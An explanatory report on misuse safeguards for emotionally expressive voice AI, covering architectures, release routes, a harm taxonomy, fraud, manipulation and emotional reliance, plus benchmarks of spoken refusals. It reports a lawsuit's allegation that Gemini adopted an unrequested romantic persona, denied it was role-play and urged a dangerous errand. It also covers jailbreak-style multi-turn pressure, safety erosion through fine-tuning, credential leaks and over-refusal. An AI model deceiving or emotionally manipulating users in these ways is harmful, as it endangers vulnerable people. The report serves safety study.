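# Misuse safeguards for emotionally expressive voice AI released to the public

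## How expressive voice models work and how they reach the public

An expressive voice model is an AI model whose speech conveys emotion through tone, timing, laughter or breath. It may also respond to emotion in the user's voice. OpenAI demonstrated one, GPT-4o, in May 2024, and about two years later the technology was in ordinary consumer apps. In April 2026, ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) announced that the Chinese company had moved its Doubao app, which has hundreds of millions of users, to a new voice model, Seeduplex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a similar change to ChatGPT Voice in July.

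A voice that laughs at the right moment is pleasant to talk to, but it can also help someone deceive or harm another person. Developers build safeguards against such misuse. The misuse a safeguard can catch depends a good deal on how audio passes through the system and on who holds the model's files.

Speech includes words, prosody (pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses), and nonverbal sounds such as sobs, sighs and laughter. Voice systems differ mostly in how they handle prosody and nonverbal sounds, which a transcript leaves out.

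### The cascade

A cascade is a voice system that turns speech into text, writes a text reply, and then reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, with a separate model for each step. A voice activity detector usually determines when the user has finished speaking. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic rule, which is to start answering once the user has been quiet for about 300 milliseconds. A system that follows this rule interrupts people who stop to think.

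Suppose a user says "I'm fine" while crying. The speech recogniser transcribes only the words, so the language model receives the same text as it would from a cheerful user. Unless something earlier in the conversation revealed the sadness, the model will probably answer as if all were well. The speech synthesiser then reads out the answer in whatever tone suits the text. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an engineering account of OpenAI's voice systems, reports that cascades of this kind ignored cues such as tone and pacing.

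The cascade does make conversations convenient for a developer to inspect, though, because the user's words are text before they reach the language model, and the reply is text before it becomes speech. A filter can check the reply and block it before anyone hears it, although many systems synthesise speech sentence by sentence to save time, so the filter may have only one sentence to judge by. But if a crying user says "I'm fine", the filter receives only those words, and a developer who wants to detect the crying has to analyse the audio separately.

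### Speech-to-speech models and audio tokens

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without depending on a transcript in between. Most such models work like text language models, which predict the next token from a fixed list of words and word pieces. Sound has no such list, so engineers create one using a codec, a program that converts sound into audio tokens and back. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) introduced a codec named Mimi in *Moshi*, along with a conversational model, also called Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai. Several later voice models reuse Mimi.

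Mimi takes in sound as 24,000 measurements per second. According to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), its encoder divides the sound into 12.5 frames per second and assigns eight tokens to each frame. Each 80-millisecond frame therefore reduces 1,920 measurements to eight whole numbers. Mimi is trained to put the meaning of the speech in the first token, while the other seven hold acoustic detail, such as the pitch and colour of the voice. Lu and colleagues give the total data rate as 1.1 kilobits per second, which works out to 11 bits per token, or 2,048 possible values.

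Moshi then processes three streams at once: the user's audio, its own audio, and the text of what it is saying. According to the summary in *RetroThinker* (2026), at each step a large network takes in all three and predicts the next piece of text, and a smaller network predicts the eight audio tokens that go with it. Mimi's decoder turns those tokens into 80 milliseconds of sound, and the process repeats. Some newer models use continuous numerical values instead of tokens, which preserves more acoustic detail but means they can't use some of the existing tools for text models.

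If the crying user's "I'm fine" lasts two seconds, the text amounts to two or three tokens and Mimi's version to 200. The unsteady pitch, the caught breath and the gap before "fine" can leave traces in those 200 tokens. Whether they do depends on the codec. An early family of audio tokens preserved what a person said but lost the speaker's identity and prosody, so a model that relied on them would have missed the crying, much as a cascade does. Even when the tokens keep this information, a model trained on little speech from distressed people may still answer cheerfully.

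### Full duplex

A speech-to-speech model can still take turns like a cascade. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the predecessor of GPT-Live, handled audio within a single model but waited for silence before it replied. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the telephone. *One model talks another one thinks* contrasts this with a walkie-talkie, whose users take turns.

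Full-duplex voice models produce output continuously, even when they are quiet. *Moshi* describes a model that "always generates sound, either speech or silence", so it predicts silence just as it predicts speech. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) extends this with thirteen pause tokens and others that mark the start and end of a turn. The same training teaches the model what to say and when to say it. This lets a full-duplex model murmur "mhmm" while the user is talking, or start laughing before the user finishes a joke.

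Full duplex does not require a speech-to-speech model. Google Duplex, which Google demonstrated in 2018 with calls to a hair salon and a restaurant, was a cascade with carefully tuned timing. Most recent systems do combine full duplex with a speech-to-speech model, however, so developers can no longer check the complete reply as text before it is spoken. They can check only the incoming audio, the outgoing audio, any text the model produces alongside its speech, and whatever transcript a recogniser can make during the conversation.

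In GPT-Live, the user and assistant can talk over each other, but parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate messages from each, Uberti and Malkani write. A server therefore has to divide the overlapping speech into messages, using partial transcripts and timing. The wording of the newest message, and even its speaker, can change as more sound arrives. Finalizing the message early leads to mistakes, but waiting delays the features that need the transcript.

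The voice model may have received the crying user's sobs, but a check that reads the transcript gets only "I'm fine", as it would in a cascade. The model can therefore have more information than the software that supervises it. The gap is even wider in Dessa, a model that the payments company Block announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Jack Dorsey's Block unveils new voice AI model* (2026) reports that Block trained it on sound alone, with no transcription layer, so anyone who wants to check its words as text must add an external speech recogniser.

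### Where the expressiveness comes from

Voice models seem to become expressive mainly by training on recorded conversation. The clearest evidence is PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model that Roy, Raiman and colleagues made by training Moshi further (*NVIDIA PersonaPlex*). They used 1,217 hours of unscripted human conversation and 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue, which language models scripted and a speech synthesiser read aloud. The model took its manner of speaking from the human recordings, which covered few topics but were full of natural interruptions and hesitations. It learned to stick to a task from the synthetic dialogue, which covered many roles but sounded flatter. *The R&D story behind Sesame AI* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Sesame, a San Francisco start-up, used far more audio, training its speech model on about one million hours of publicly available recordings.

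A model can learn some conversational behaviour from synthetic speech alone. In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) trained a full-duplex model on roughly 2,000 hours of synthetic speech in two days on four graphics processors. They report that the model follows instructions about how often to interrupt or murmur agreement. The two findings are compatible, since a well-timed "mhmm" is probably easier to synthesise than a voice breaking with emotion.

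Actors can perform on request emotions that are rare in everyday recordings. Nuance Labs, a Seattle start-up, licensed the voice and face of its avatar Emma from an actress and worked with her to capture her speaking patterns, according to Black Enterprise's *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar ‘Emma’ Digital Blackface* (2026).

Style instructions act later, when the model is in use. A company can set GPT-Live-1's tone, pace and conversational style through a system prompt, the text it gives the model before a conversation begins. PersonaPlex accepts a written role and a voice sample. In one demonstration, a few lines of text gave it the role of an astronaut with a failing reactor, and it spoke with suitable stress and urgency, although its further training had covered only casual talk, question answering and customer service.

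The last source is preference training, in which people compare two replies and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. It is routine for text models, but little has been published about its use for expressive speech. Kyutai's slide deck *Moshi*, about the model of the same name, mentions forthcoming work with direct preference optimisation, a common form of the method. OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with its predecessor for pleasantness and flow. It reports this as evaluation and does not say whether such judgments also shaped the training. If they do, the training will favour whatever raters enjoy in a short conversation, which may well be warmth.

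### Conversation and text-to-speech

A conversational model produces its own words, while a text-to-speech tool reads words that someone else supplies. TechRadar's *The AI That Cried AAAAAAHHH!* describes one such text-to-speech tool, Dia, an open tool from the two-person Nari Labs that performs written cues such as "(coughs)" and can scream convincingly. A developer can train a conversational model to decline a topic, but the comparable safeguard for a text-to-speech tool is a check on the script, which may not exist.

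Some products are hard to classify, so it is useful to ask who or what chooses the words. Unlike ordinary text-to-speech, Sesame's speech model adapts its delivery to the preceding conversation. But the words of Maya, the character in the company's demonstration, came from a separate text model, Google's Gemma, according to The Decoder's *Sesame releases CSM-1B AI voice generator as open source* (2025). Mediafax's *Siri rămâne în urmă* reports that Inworld's Realtime TTS-2, despite having "text-to-speech" in its name, infers the user's emotional state from tone, rhythm and pitch, and adjusts its own voice to match. In a cascade, such a tool could restore some of what is lost when "I'm fine" is transcribed.

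### Five release routes

A developer can let selected researchers or organisations study a model before a general release, or instead of one. Block did this with Dessa, offering early access to a small group of AI safety researchers. The developer decides who gets access and on what conditions, and can withdraw it as long as the model runs on the developer's own machines.

In a public demonstration, anyone can try the model, usually on a website, before it is a finished product. Sesame presented its voices Maya and Miles this way, and Nuance Labs did the same with Emma. The developer controls the model, the voice and the session length, and can shut the demonstration down, but has little influence over who uses it.

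A consumer product is a finished service that the developer runs for the public, such as ChatGPT Voice. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. The developer of such a product controls nearly everything the user encounters, including the choice of voices, the instructions to the model, the accounts and the checks on each conversation.

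A programming interface, or API, lets other companies connect their software to a model that stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to such customers in September 2026 at five cents a minute, with custom voices available only on application (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The developer controls the model and the catalogue of voices, and can cut a customer off. The customer writes the system prompt and decides who will talk to the model and for what purpose.

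Open weights are model files that anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. Moshi, PersonaPlex and CSM-1B, a small version of Sesame's model, are available in this form. The developer controls only what it trains into the files before publication and the wording of the licence.

One company may release its voice technology in several ways at once. Sesame let the public talk to its characters Maya and Miles, but left their voices out of the download when it published CSM-1B.

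### Trained limits, live checks and terms of use

A trained limit is a restriction the model learns in training, such as refusing a request or keeping to one voice. A live check is software outside the model that examines a conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. GPT-Live has both. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the models to respond safely and also checks inputs and outputs during the conversation. When a check finds something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or stop the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help as text, or end the call.

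A limit trained into the model adds no delay, can draw on the full sound of the user's voice, and is copied along with the weights. But it is a learned tendency that can fail, and anyone who holds the weights can change it with more training. Moshi came with a single fixed voice and role. Under its open licence, NVIDIA's researchers used less than 5,000 hours of audio to turn it into PersonaPlex, which takes on any role a user writes. *PersonaPlex* (2026) describes the model's use of speech samples as voice cloning. The researchers did nothing improper, but once Moshi's weights were public, others could change its voice and role.

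Live checks are easier to revise because a developer can update them without changing the model. They can also take into account what the same user did in earlier sessions. But they work only while the conversation passes through a service that runs them, so a person who downloads the weights can use the model without them. In a full-duplex call, the user may also hear part of a harmful sentence before the software reacts.

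Terms of use cover facts that neither a model nor a filter can reliably work out from the audio, such as whether a frightened voice is meant for a radio play or a scam, and whether the owner of a voice agreed to have it copied. For CSM-1B, Sesame relied on written guidelines in which it asked users to avoid unauthorised voice cloning and misleading content. The Decoder found no other safeguard, although the model can clone a voice from one minute of audio. On a hosted service, a breach of the terms gives the developer a reason to close the user's account, but with open weights there is no account to close and the developer may never learn of the breach.

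## What counts as misuse of an expressive voice

Misuse is deliberately using a system to harm or deceive someone, or to obtain output that the law or the developer's rules forbid.

Using an expressive voice to trick a stranger into sending money is misuse even if the rules don't mention such calls, because there is a victim. Deliberately trying to get sexual speech in a child's voice is also misuse, even if nobody else ever hears the result. A user who gets forbidden output by accident has not misused the model, because misuse requires intent.

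A user who asks a voice model to scream insults in order to frighten a neighbour is misusing it. If the model screams insults at someone who asked for a recipe, it has malfunctioned, since neither the developer nor the user wanted this. Ordinary use can also cause harm, even when the model works as designed and the user breaks no rule. For example, a person might enjoy a friendly voice so much that they stop calling their friends. Closing an account may stop the user who is frightening the neighbour, but it does not repair a faulty model, and it could make the person who has stopped calling their friends lonelier.

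An adversarial user, who deliberately tries to make a system break its limits, is not necessarily misusing it. For example, a tester the developer hired to look for forbidden output has permission to find it. The person misusing a voice may also be someone other than the person talking to it. A company that uses a model through an API could instruct a sympathetic voice to frighten elderly callers into buying something, making the callers both users and victims.

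### The "Not My Voice!" taxonomy

Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, sorted harms from synthetic speech by who suffered them and who was responsible. They collected 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023, using three public databases and an internal one. They tried to label these with existing lists of AI harms, but the categories fitted poorly. So they borrowed the idea of a pathway, the chain of events that leads to a harm, from environmental risk assessment.

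One end of a pathway is the affected person's exposure to the system, which takes four forms.

| Exposure | What can happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the system | Someone takes the person's voice, or makes it speak words the person never said | Companies train models on voice actors' recordings |
| Interacts with the system | A synthetic voice deceives or otherwise affects the listener | A police officer believes a false bomb threat |
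| Suffers because of the system | The person loses money, or suffers harm to body, reputation or mind | Armed police enter an innocent person's home |
| Excluded from the system | The system stereotypes a group or leaves it out | Hutiri and colleagues found no incidents of either |

The people responsible for harm are either creators, who put resources into training a system, or deployers, who use an existing one with little or no further training. The NVIDIA researchers who retrained Moshi would probably count as creators, and someone who types a role into the resulting model as a deployer. Deployers who meant harm had one of five motives: fraud, lawlessness, trolling, swaying an election or polarising the public. Other harms were side effects of creators pursuing profit or entertainment, or of deployers adding a feature to a product, narrating a viewpoint or entertaining an audience. Hutiri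 and colleagues found no incident in which someone had created a speech generator to do harm.

A single label is not enough to describe swatting, in which an anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to report a nonexistent bomb or riot and the police respond in force. The caller is a deployer with a motive of lawlessness. The officer who takes the call interacts with the voice and believes it, but the police are also partly responsible because they carry out the violence. The people whose home they enter may be injured without ever hearing the voice.

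The taxonomy also separates offences that people tend to confuse. Impersonation is pretending to be a specific person, for entertainment or for fraud. Identity theft is copying someone's likeness to commit a crime, and identity hijack is taking a likeness for commercial gain without caring whose it is. By the incident numbers that Hutiri and colleagues list, 20 of the 35 cases involved impersonation, and only five of those also involved identity theft. A safeguard that detects only fraud would therefore miss most of the impersonation.

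Misuse excludes some harms that the taxonomy covers, such as those done in making a system. Companies that trained models on actors' voices under contracts signed as long ago as 2005 may have wronged the actors, but that wrong concerns how the companies made the system and what the actors had consented to, rather than how anyone uses it. Misuse also includes forbidden output that only the user hears, which has no obvious place in a taxonomy of harms.

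These are reported incidents, so their number doesn't measure how common each kind of harm is. They also end in 2023, before the public could hold long conversations with expressive voice models. That may be why the taxonomy has little detail about people who interact with a synthetic voice. It divides them into those the voice deceives and those it affects in some other way, and names no specific harms for either group.

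### Impersonation and fraud

A scammer does not need a familiar voice, since most people have never met the clerk who calls from their bank. An expressive voice can give the target an emotional reason to hurry, for example by sounding like a relative in tears or an official who is worried for the customer. A full-duplex model can also react when the target interrupts, while a slower system might leave a suspicious pause.

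Some speech tools control identity and emotion separately. Hutiri and colleagues' list of speech generation tasks includes changing the emotion in a recording while keeping the same speaker. So an impersonator could, in principle, make someone sound terrified without any recording of that person in fear.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of vishing (phishing by telephone), found that 22 listeners did worse than chance at telling human voices from synthetic ones. They listened online to the openings of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long, spoken either by American men or by American male voices from a commercial text-to-speech system. Their performance suggests that they relied on misleading cues. But with only eight clips in each condition, a few unusually stiff humans or unusually natural synthetic voices could have produced much the same result.

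The test included no cloned voices or live conversation, and no money was at stake. In a real call, the target might have more time to notice something odd, or might be too frightened to notice it. The researchers also measured recognition rather than persuasion, and a listener can pay despite suspecting that a voice is synthetic, or hang up despite believing it is human.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of emotion, because it compared a synthetic voice with a human one. To measure how much distress contributes, researchers would need to play the same words in the same voice, once calmly and once in distress, and compare how many listeners agreed to a request.

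Emotional expression probably contributes nothing to some frauds. Hutiri and colleagues describe journalists who cloned their own voices to expose weaknesses in the voice authentication that banks and tax offices use. This software checks who is speaking, so sounding convincingly emotional would not help to fool it.

### Hate, threats and sexual speech

"I know where you live" is a sensible thing for a regular taxi driver to say, but it is a threat when spoken in a low, slow voice on an anonymous call. A check based only on the words may miss the threat or interrupt the driver. Hateful speech can also depend on delivery, as when a mocking imitation of an accent insults a whole group with harmless words.

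A spoken threat can be effective without an expressive voice. Hutiri and colleagues attribute the added danger of synthetic voices in swatting to anonymity and the number of calls one person can make. A flat synthetic voice would allow both. A panicked voice might convince more officers, but the incident reports include no comparison of the two.

Sexual speech relies heavily on nonverbal sounds such as breath and moans. Whether it is misuse depends partly on the product, since a developer may allow it between consenting adults or forbid it altogether. Using a real person's cloned voice for it without their consent harms that person, even if the product allows sexual speech.

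Child-like voices need separate treatment. Synthetic children's voices have ordinary uses in audiobooks and cartoons, and a sexual script may not mention age, so a developer cannot identify sexual content in a child-like voice by checking only the script or only the choice of voice. A user's assurance that the character is an adult does not change how the recording sounds. A developer therefore has good reason to judge the audio itself, and to forbid such recordings even when no real child's voice was copied.

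### Emotional manipulation of a third party

Emotional manipulation means influencing someone's feelings to get them to believe or do something, in a way that would probably fail if they understood what was happening. Suppose a man sets up a warm, patient AI voice to befriend his widowed aunt and slowly turn her against her daughter. This would be manipulation even if the aunt enjoyed every call, no single sentence was false or cruel, and no money changed hands.

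In a case like this, the warmth is the main means of harm, whereas in a bank scam it only supports a false story. A person doing this without a model would have to keep up the affection for months, but software can repeat it every evening for many targets at once.

Such a campaign is also hard to detect from any one conversation, because comforting a lonely woman is a good use of a voice model. The calls are misuse because of the nephew's purpose and the aunt's ignorance of it. To detect that, someone would need to know who set up the calls and what they were leading to over several weeks.

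### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance is dependence on an AI system for emotional support to a degree that harms the user or displaces their relationships with other people. It is the hardest case for the definition of misuse because there may be no attacker, and the harm comes from the user wanting company and the system providing it. Regular use alone does not count as reliance. Someone who talks to a voice model every night but sees their friends as much as before has come to no obvious harm.

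The best available test of whether an expressive voice makes reliance worse found no significant effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. They assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it. In the revised abstract, they report no significant effects from any of the experimental conditions.

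Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so it is unclear whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people talk to chatbots more.

According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, the two voices both used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with its standard system message and differed only in a short personality instruction at the end of that message. One instruction told the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. The other told it to be formal and efficient, and to keep a neutral tone whatever the user felt.

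This comes closer than most experiments to testing expressiveness, but it still does not isolate the effect of sound. A model instructed to be engaging will probably choose more sympathetic words as well as a more sympathetic tone. Separating the two would require keeping the words fixed and changing only the delivery, which is difficult in a free conversation.

The null result also has limits. A trial of this size can miss a small average effect or a severe effect on a few people, and four weeks may be too short for friendships to weaken. Because all three modes involved a chatbot, comparing them cannot show whether using one at all is harmful. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, addressed that question with 183 people and a control group that used no companion chatbot, but they tested a text chatbot. Advanced Voice Mode was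 also not full duplex, so the trial does not show how people respond to newer full-duplex voices.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

A trial that reports averages could easily miss a case like Jonathan Gavalas's. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had drawn him into delusions and encouraged his death. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the lawsuit's claims that Gavalas spoke to a synthetic voice as his "AI wife" and came to believe it was conscious.

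Gavalas began in August 2025 with ordinary requests, such as help with writing, shopping and travel. On 12 August, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, he started using Gemini Live, a voice service that responds to emotion in the user's voice. That night he told it, "you're way too real". Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that the family alleges Gemini's tone then changed and it took on a persona he had never asked for. It allegedly called him its husband and king. In late September, the family says, it sent him to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. He went armed with knives, but no truck came. He died a few days later.

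Google's spokesperson described the conversations as fantasy role-playing. The company says Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, but concedes that its models "are not perfect". His family says that when Gavalas asked whether the conversations were role-play, Gemini told him they were not.

The two sides also describe the safeguards differently. The family alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* quotes the complaint as alleging that no self-harm detection was triggered and no human intervened. These claims may be compatible with Google's. A model can be trained to give a hotline number even if no live check stops the conversation, and a flag for sensitive content does not necessarily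 prompt human review. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien it was unclear whether the most alarming exchanges had ever reached a human reviewer.

The Gavalas case is a reason to study emotional voices in long conversations, but it cannot establish what the voice contributed. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* links the escalation to "affective dialog", the feature that detects and responds to a user's emotions. The timing is poor evidence for that link, because Google introduced memory of past conversations the day after Gavalas first used Gemini Live, and within days he had also paid for a more capable model. Any of these changes could have mattered, and so could the end of his marriage. The Miami Herald notes that the lawsuit gives no full transcripts, and at least some of his last messages were written.

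Under the definition of misuse, a person brings the harmful purpose and uses the system as a tool. In the family's account, the plan to attack a truck came from the chatbot, and a man who believed in it followed along. Nobody in the case calls this misuse. The family's lawyers say it "was not a malfunction" and claim that Google designed Gemini to stay in character and keep users engaged through emotional dependency. Google treats the case more like a malfunction, replying that its models are imperfect.

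A person who comes to rely on an expressive voice is not misusing it. If a company deliberately used a voice to make lonely customers dependent and then exploited them, the company would be misusing it. Otherwise, reliance is a harm of ordinary use or bad design. This distinction affects the remedy, because a safeguard that treats the user as an adversary would target the wrong person.

### Four cases at the edge

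An actor asks a voice model to play a kidnapper so that she can rehearse a scene. The threat may sound as chilling as a real one, but she intends no harm and deceives nobody. If the developer's rules forbid all threats and she knowingly tries to get around them, her harmless rehearsal counts as misuse because she is seeking forbidden output. In that case the rule is at fault, and refusing her would be over-refusal, the rejection of a legitimate request. A narrower rule might forbid only threats aimed at a real person. Even then, she could later send the recording to someone she wants to frighten, and the developer could not have detected that from the rehearsal.

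A father, while alive, agrees that his daughter may recreate his voice after his death. Hutiri and colleagues treat making the dead speak as a possible violation of their right to decide about their own identity. His agreement answers that objection for the uses he had in mind, perhaps bedtime stories for his grandchildren. If she has the voice announce that he wanted her to inherit the house, she is deceiving her relatives, and his consent does not cover it. Even if she uses the voice exactly as he wished, his other children may be harmed by the distress of hearing it, but she would not be misusing it.

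An adult asks a voice model for romantic talk, knowing it is a machine and involving nobody else. This is ordinary use on a service that allows it. On a service that forbids it, a single request is hardly an attack, though persistent attempts to get around the refusal would be misuse in the narrow sense of seeking forbidden output. The answer changes if he wants the voice of a colleague who has not agreed, or a voice that sounds like a child. If he comes to depend on the conversations, the developer may need to respond, but he still has not misused the model. It also matters that he asked for romantic talk. In the Gavalas case, the family alleges that the romantic persona appeared without a request.

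Callers who hide that a voice is synthetic are harder to judge. A man who has lost his speech might use an expressive voice to book a table and not mention it. The restaurant gets a real customer and loses nothing by not knowing. A charity might make the same voice falter as it describes a childhood illness that nobody had. The donor gives money because she believes a person is sharing a memory, so hiding the source deceives her about something that affects her decision. Most calls fall between these two. A salesperson's synthetic voice might accurately describe a product to someone who would have hung up on a machine. It is deception if the voice claims to be human when she asks, but the definition gives no clear answer if she never asks. The caller could remove the doubt by telling her at the start.

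## Limits that can be trained into a speech model

An expressive voice model can be misused through what it says, how it says it, or what it claims to be. Developers can train limits on all three, but a model may follow one limit while breaking another. For example, reading a weather forecast in a sexual whisper could break a limit on vocal delivery without breaking one on content.

### Content, manner and persona

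A content limit restricts what the model says. A manner limit restricts how it sounds, including its prosody and nonverbal sounds such as moans and sobs. A persona limit restricts what the model claims or pretends to be. The examples below are invented.

| Limit | The user says | Acceptable answer | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "Write a call where I pretend to be someone's bank, and read it to me" | Declines, and offers to explain how to recognise such calls | A charity wants the script for a fraud-awareness evening |
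| Manner: sexual sounds | "Read me the forecast and moan between the sentences" | Reads the forecast in its normal voice | A novelist wants to hear a love scene read breathlessly |
| Manner: menace | "Say 'see you tomorrow' so that my ex-wife gets scared" | Declines to say it | An actor wants the same line for a thriller and will keep the recording |
| Manner: feigned distress | "Cry and ask my mum for money" | Declines, and offers to help with an honest request | A trainee counsellor wants to practise with a sobbing client |
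| Manner: pressure to stay | "I'm going to bed now" | Says goodnight cheerfully and stops | Says goodnight in a voice that drops slightly, from politeness or disappointment |
| Persona: being an AI | "Wait, are you a real person?" | Says that it is an AI | The user earlier asked for a detective who never breaks character |
| Persona: feeling or need | "Will you be lonely when I go?" | Says that it is an AI and that nobody needs to stay for its sake | Says "I enjoyed that" as an ordinary courtesy |

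A limit against making users feel guilty about leaving protects them from the product itself. A user who says she is going to bed, for example, has asked for nothing improper. The limit is hard to write down because tone of voice alone can make her feel guilty, even when the words contain no reproach.

Persona depends on both words and sound. A model that says it is an AI and then sobs when the user leaves contradicts itself. With the detective, a sensible rule is that the model should drop the fiction for a sincere question but not for one asked by another character in the story. Often only the user's tone shows which kind of question it is, so a model that ignores prosody will apply the rule badly. Mistakes can be serious, as in the exchange about role-play that Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges.

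OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contains an early set of published rules for a speech model. GPT-4o was to speak only in preset voices, to refuse to identify people by their voices, and to refuse to guess how intelligent a speaker was. In a limited early release, OpenAI also told it not to sing. The company restricted erotic and violent speech because it may be more evocative or harmful aloud than in writing. It enforced this restriction by transcribing the user's request and checking the text for erotic or violent language. That check would miss a request to say "see you tomorrow" lower and slower, because the request contains no such language.

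### How developers train the limits

Developers can limit what a speech model learns by leaving some recordings out of its training data. OpenAI filtered explicit, hateful and violent material from GPT-4o's training data, but found that most of the effective safety work came later, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context. Whether an emotional way of speaking is harmful depends heavily on context. Removing every recording of sobbing might stop a model from sobbing for a scammer, but it could also leave the model unable to recognise that a user is crying.

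After this general training, the developer can supply example dialogues in audio, and the model learns to imitate the replies. OpenAI taught GPT-4o to keep to its assigned voice this way, using audio examples in which every model reply was in the voice that the system message specified. Actors could likewise record hundreds of light, friendly goodbyes for a model to imitate. Such examples are expensive because, as *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out, people have to label the speaking style of each request and perform each reply expressively.

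Preference training needs fewer performances, because a person or program only has to score the model's own replies. Developers can also add adversarial examples, which pair requests designed to break a limit with the replies the model should give. These examples need to be matched with similar but harmless requests, such as an actor's line from a thriller alongside a threat to an ex-wife. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds angry.

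### Why the score has to include the sound

Suppose a user says goodnight and the model produces eight replies. Four say "Sleep well", two cheerfully and two in tears. The other four say "Don't leave me". A program reads the transcripts and scores "Sleep well" as 1 and "Don't leave me" as 0.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reply with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is the reply's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. Here μ and σ are both 0.5, and all four versions of "Sleep well" score 1, so each has an advantage of +1. The training therefore encourages the tearful version as strongly as the cheerful one.

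If the program scored the audio and gave the tearful replies 0, the two cheerful replies would have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, and only then would the training discourage tears. A transcript-based score can still change a model's tone by accident, since some words tend to go with some sounds, but the developer can't control the direction of the change.

Listeners notice differences in how a reply is spoken. In one part of *ParaS2S*, four speech synthesisers read the same replies, and human experts rated how well each reply suited what the user had said and how they had said it. The synthesisers' average ratings ranged from 3.97 to 4.47 out of 5.

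A program that processes speech is harder to build than one that processes text. When Yang and colleagues asked an audio model from OpenAI to score spoken exchanges directly, its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It often inferred the speaker's emotion from the words. So they trained separate models to describe emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, using recordings of the same sentence spoken in different styles so that the models had to rely on the voice. A text model then scored each exchange from the transcript and these descriptions. The correlation rose to 0.72, or 0.78 when the researchers supplied the correct description of the user's voice.

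They used this judge to train a smaller scoring model, then used that model to train Kimi-Audio, an open speech model, with GRPO. Kimi-Audio's score on their five-point scale rose from 2.35 to 3.96 after imitating example dialogues, and to 4.38 after GRPO. With GRPO, 20 hours of example dialogues worked better than imitation of 100 hours.

This is good evidence that developers can train manner, but ParaS2S rewards a reply for being fitting, even if it is unsafe. A sorrowful goodbye to a sorrowful user might score well. To train a manner limit, a developer would have to write it into the judge's instructions, and the judge would have to detect violations reliably. When the judge had to infer the user's style, it agreed with people less on emotion (0.68) than on age (0.82), and most manner limits concern something like emotion.

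### From text to speech

Many speech models start as text models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals may not survive the change to speech. A spoken request reaches the network in a different form from a written one, so the model has to treat the two as equivalent before the old training applies. Audio training may also weaken the refusals, since *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training on even harmless recordings can do so. Finally, text training contains no examples in which the danger lies only in the sound.

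When the words of a request are themselves harmful, models that refuse it in text usually refuse it in speech too. OpenAI converted its text safety tests into speech for GPT-4o and found that the score for avoiding unsafe replies fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models and variants on 22 tasks in English and Chinese. All the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of plainly harmful requests, and speech made little difference. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech. Under sustained pressure over several turns, however, most models refused fewer than 15% of harmful written requests. Refusals of spoken requests also fell, though less far.

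Full-duplex conversation does not by itself seem to make refusal much harder. In *MTR-DuplexBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) put harmful spoken requests to Moshi and three other systems for ten rounds, with and without interruptions. Average refusal rates stayed at about 89% or higher. But each round used a randomly chosen request, so the test did not include repeated pressure on the same point. The grader, a text-capable OpenAI model, checked only whether a reply avoided harmful content, so a useless reply could pass. Moshi answered only 42% of ordinary questions successfully over the ten rounds, so some of its apparent refusals may have been confused replies.

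Some content limits do not carry over from text to speech. *VoxSafeBench* tested models with requests to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, which a cautious assistant should redact. Gemini-3-Pro leaked them in 24% of written requests and 78% of clearly spoken ones. Gemini-3-Flash correctly classified 98% of the English spoken items when asked whether they were sensitive, yet leaked the details in 89% of them.

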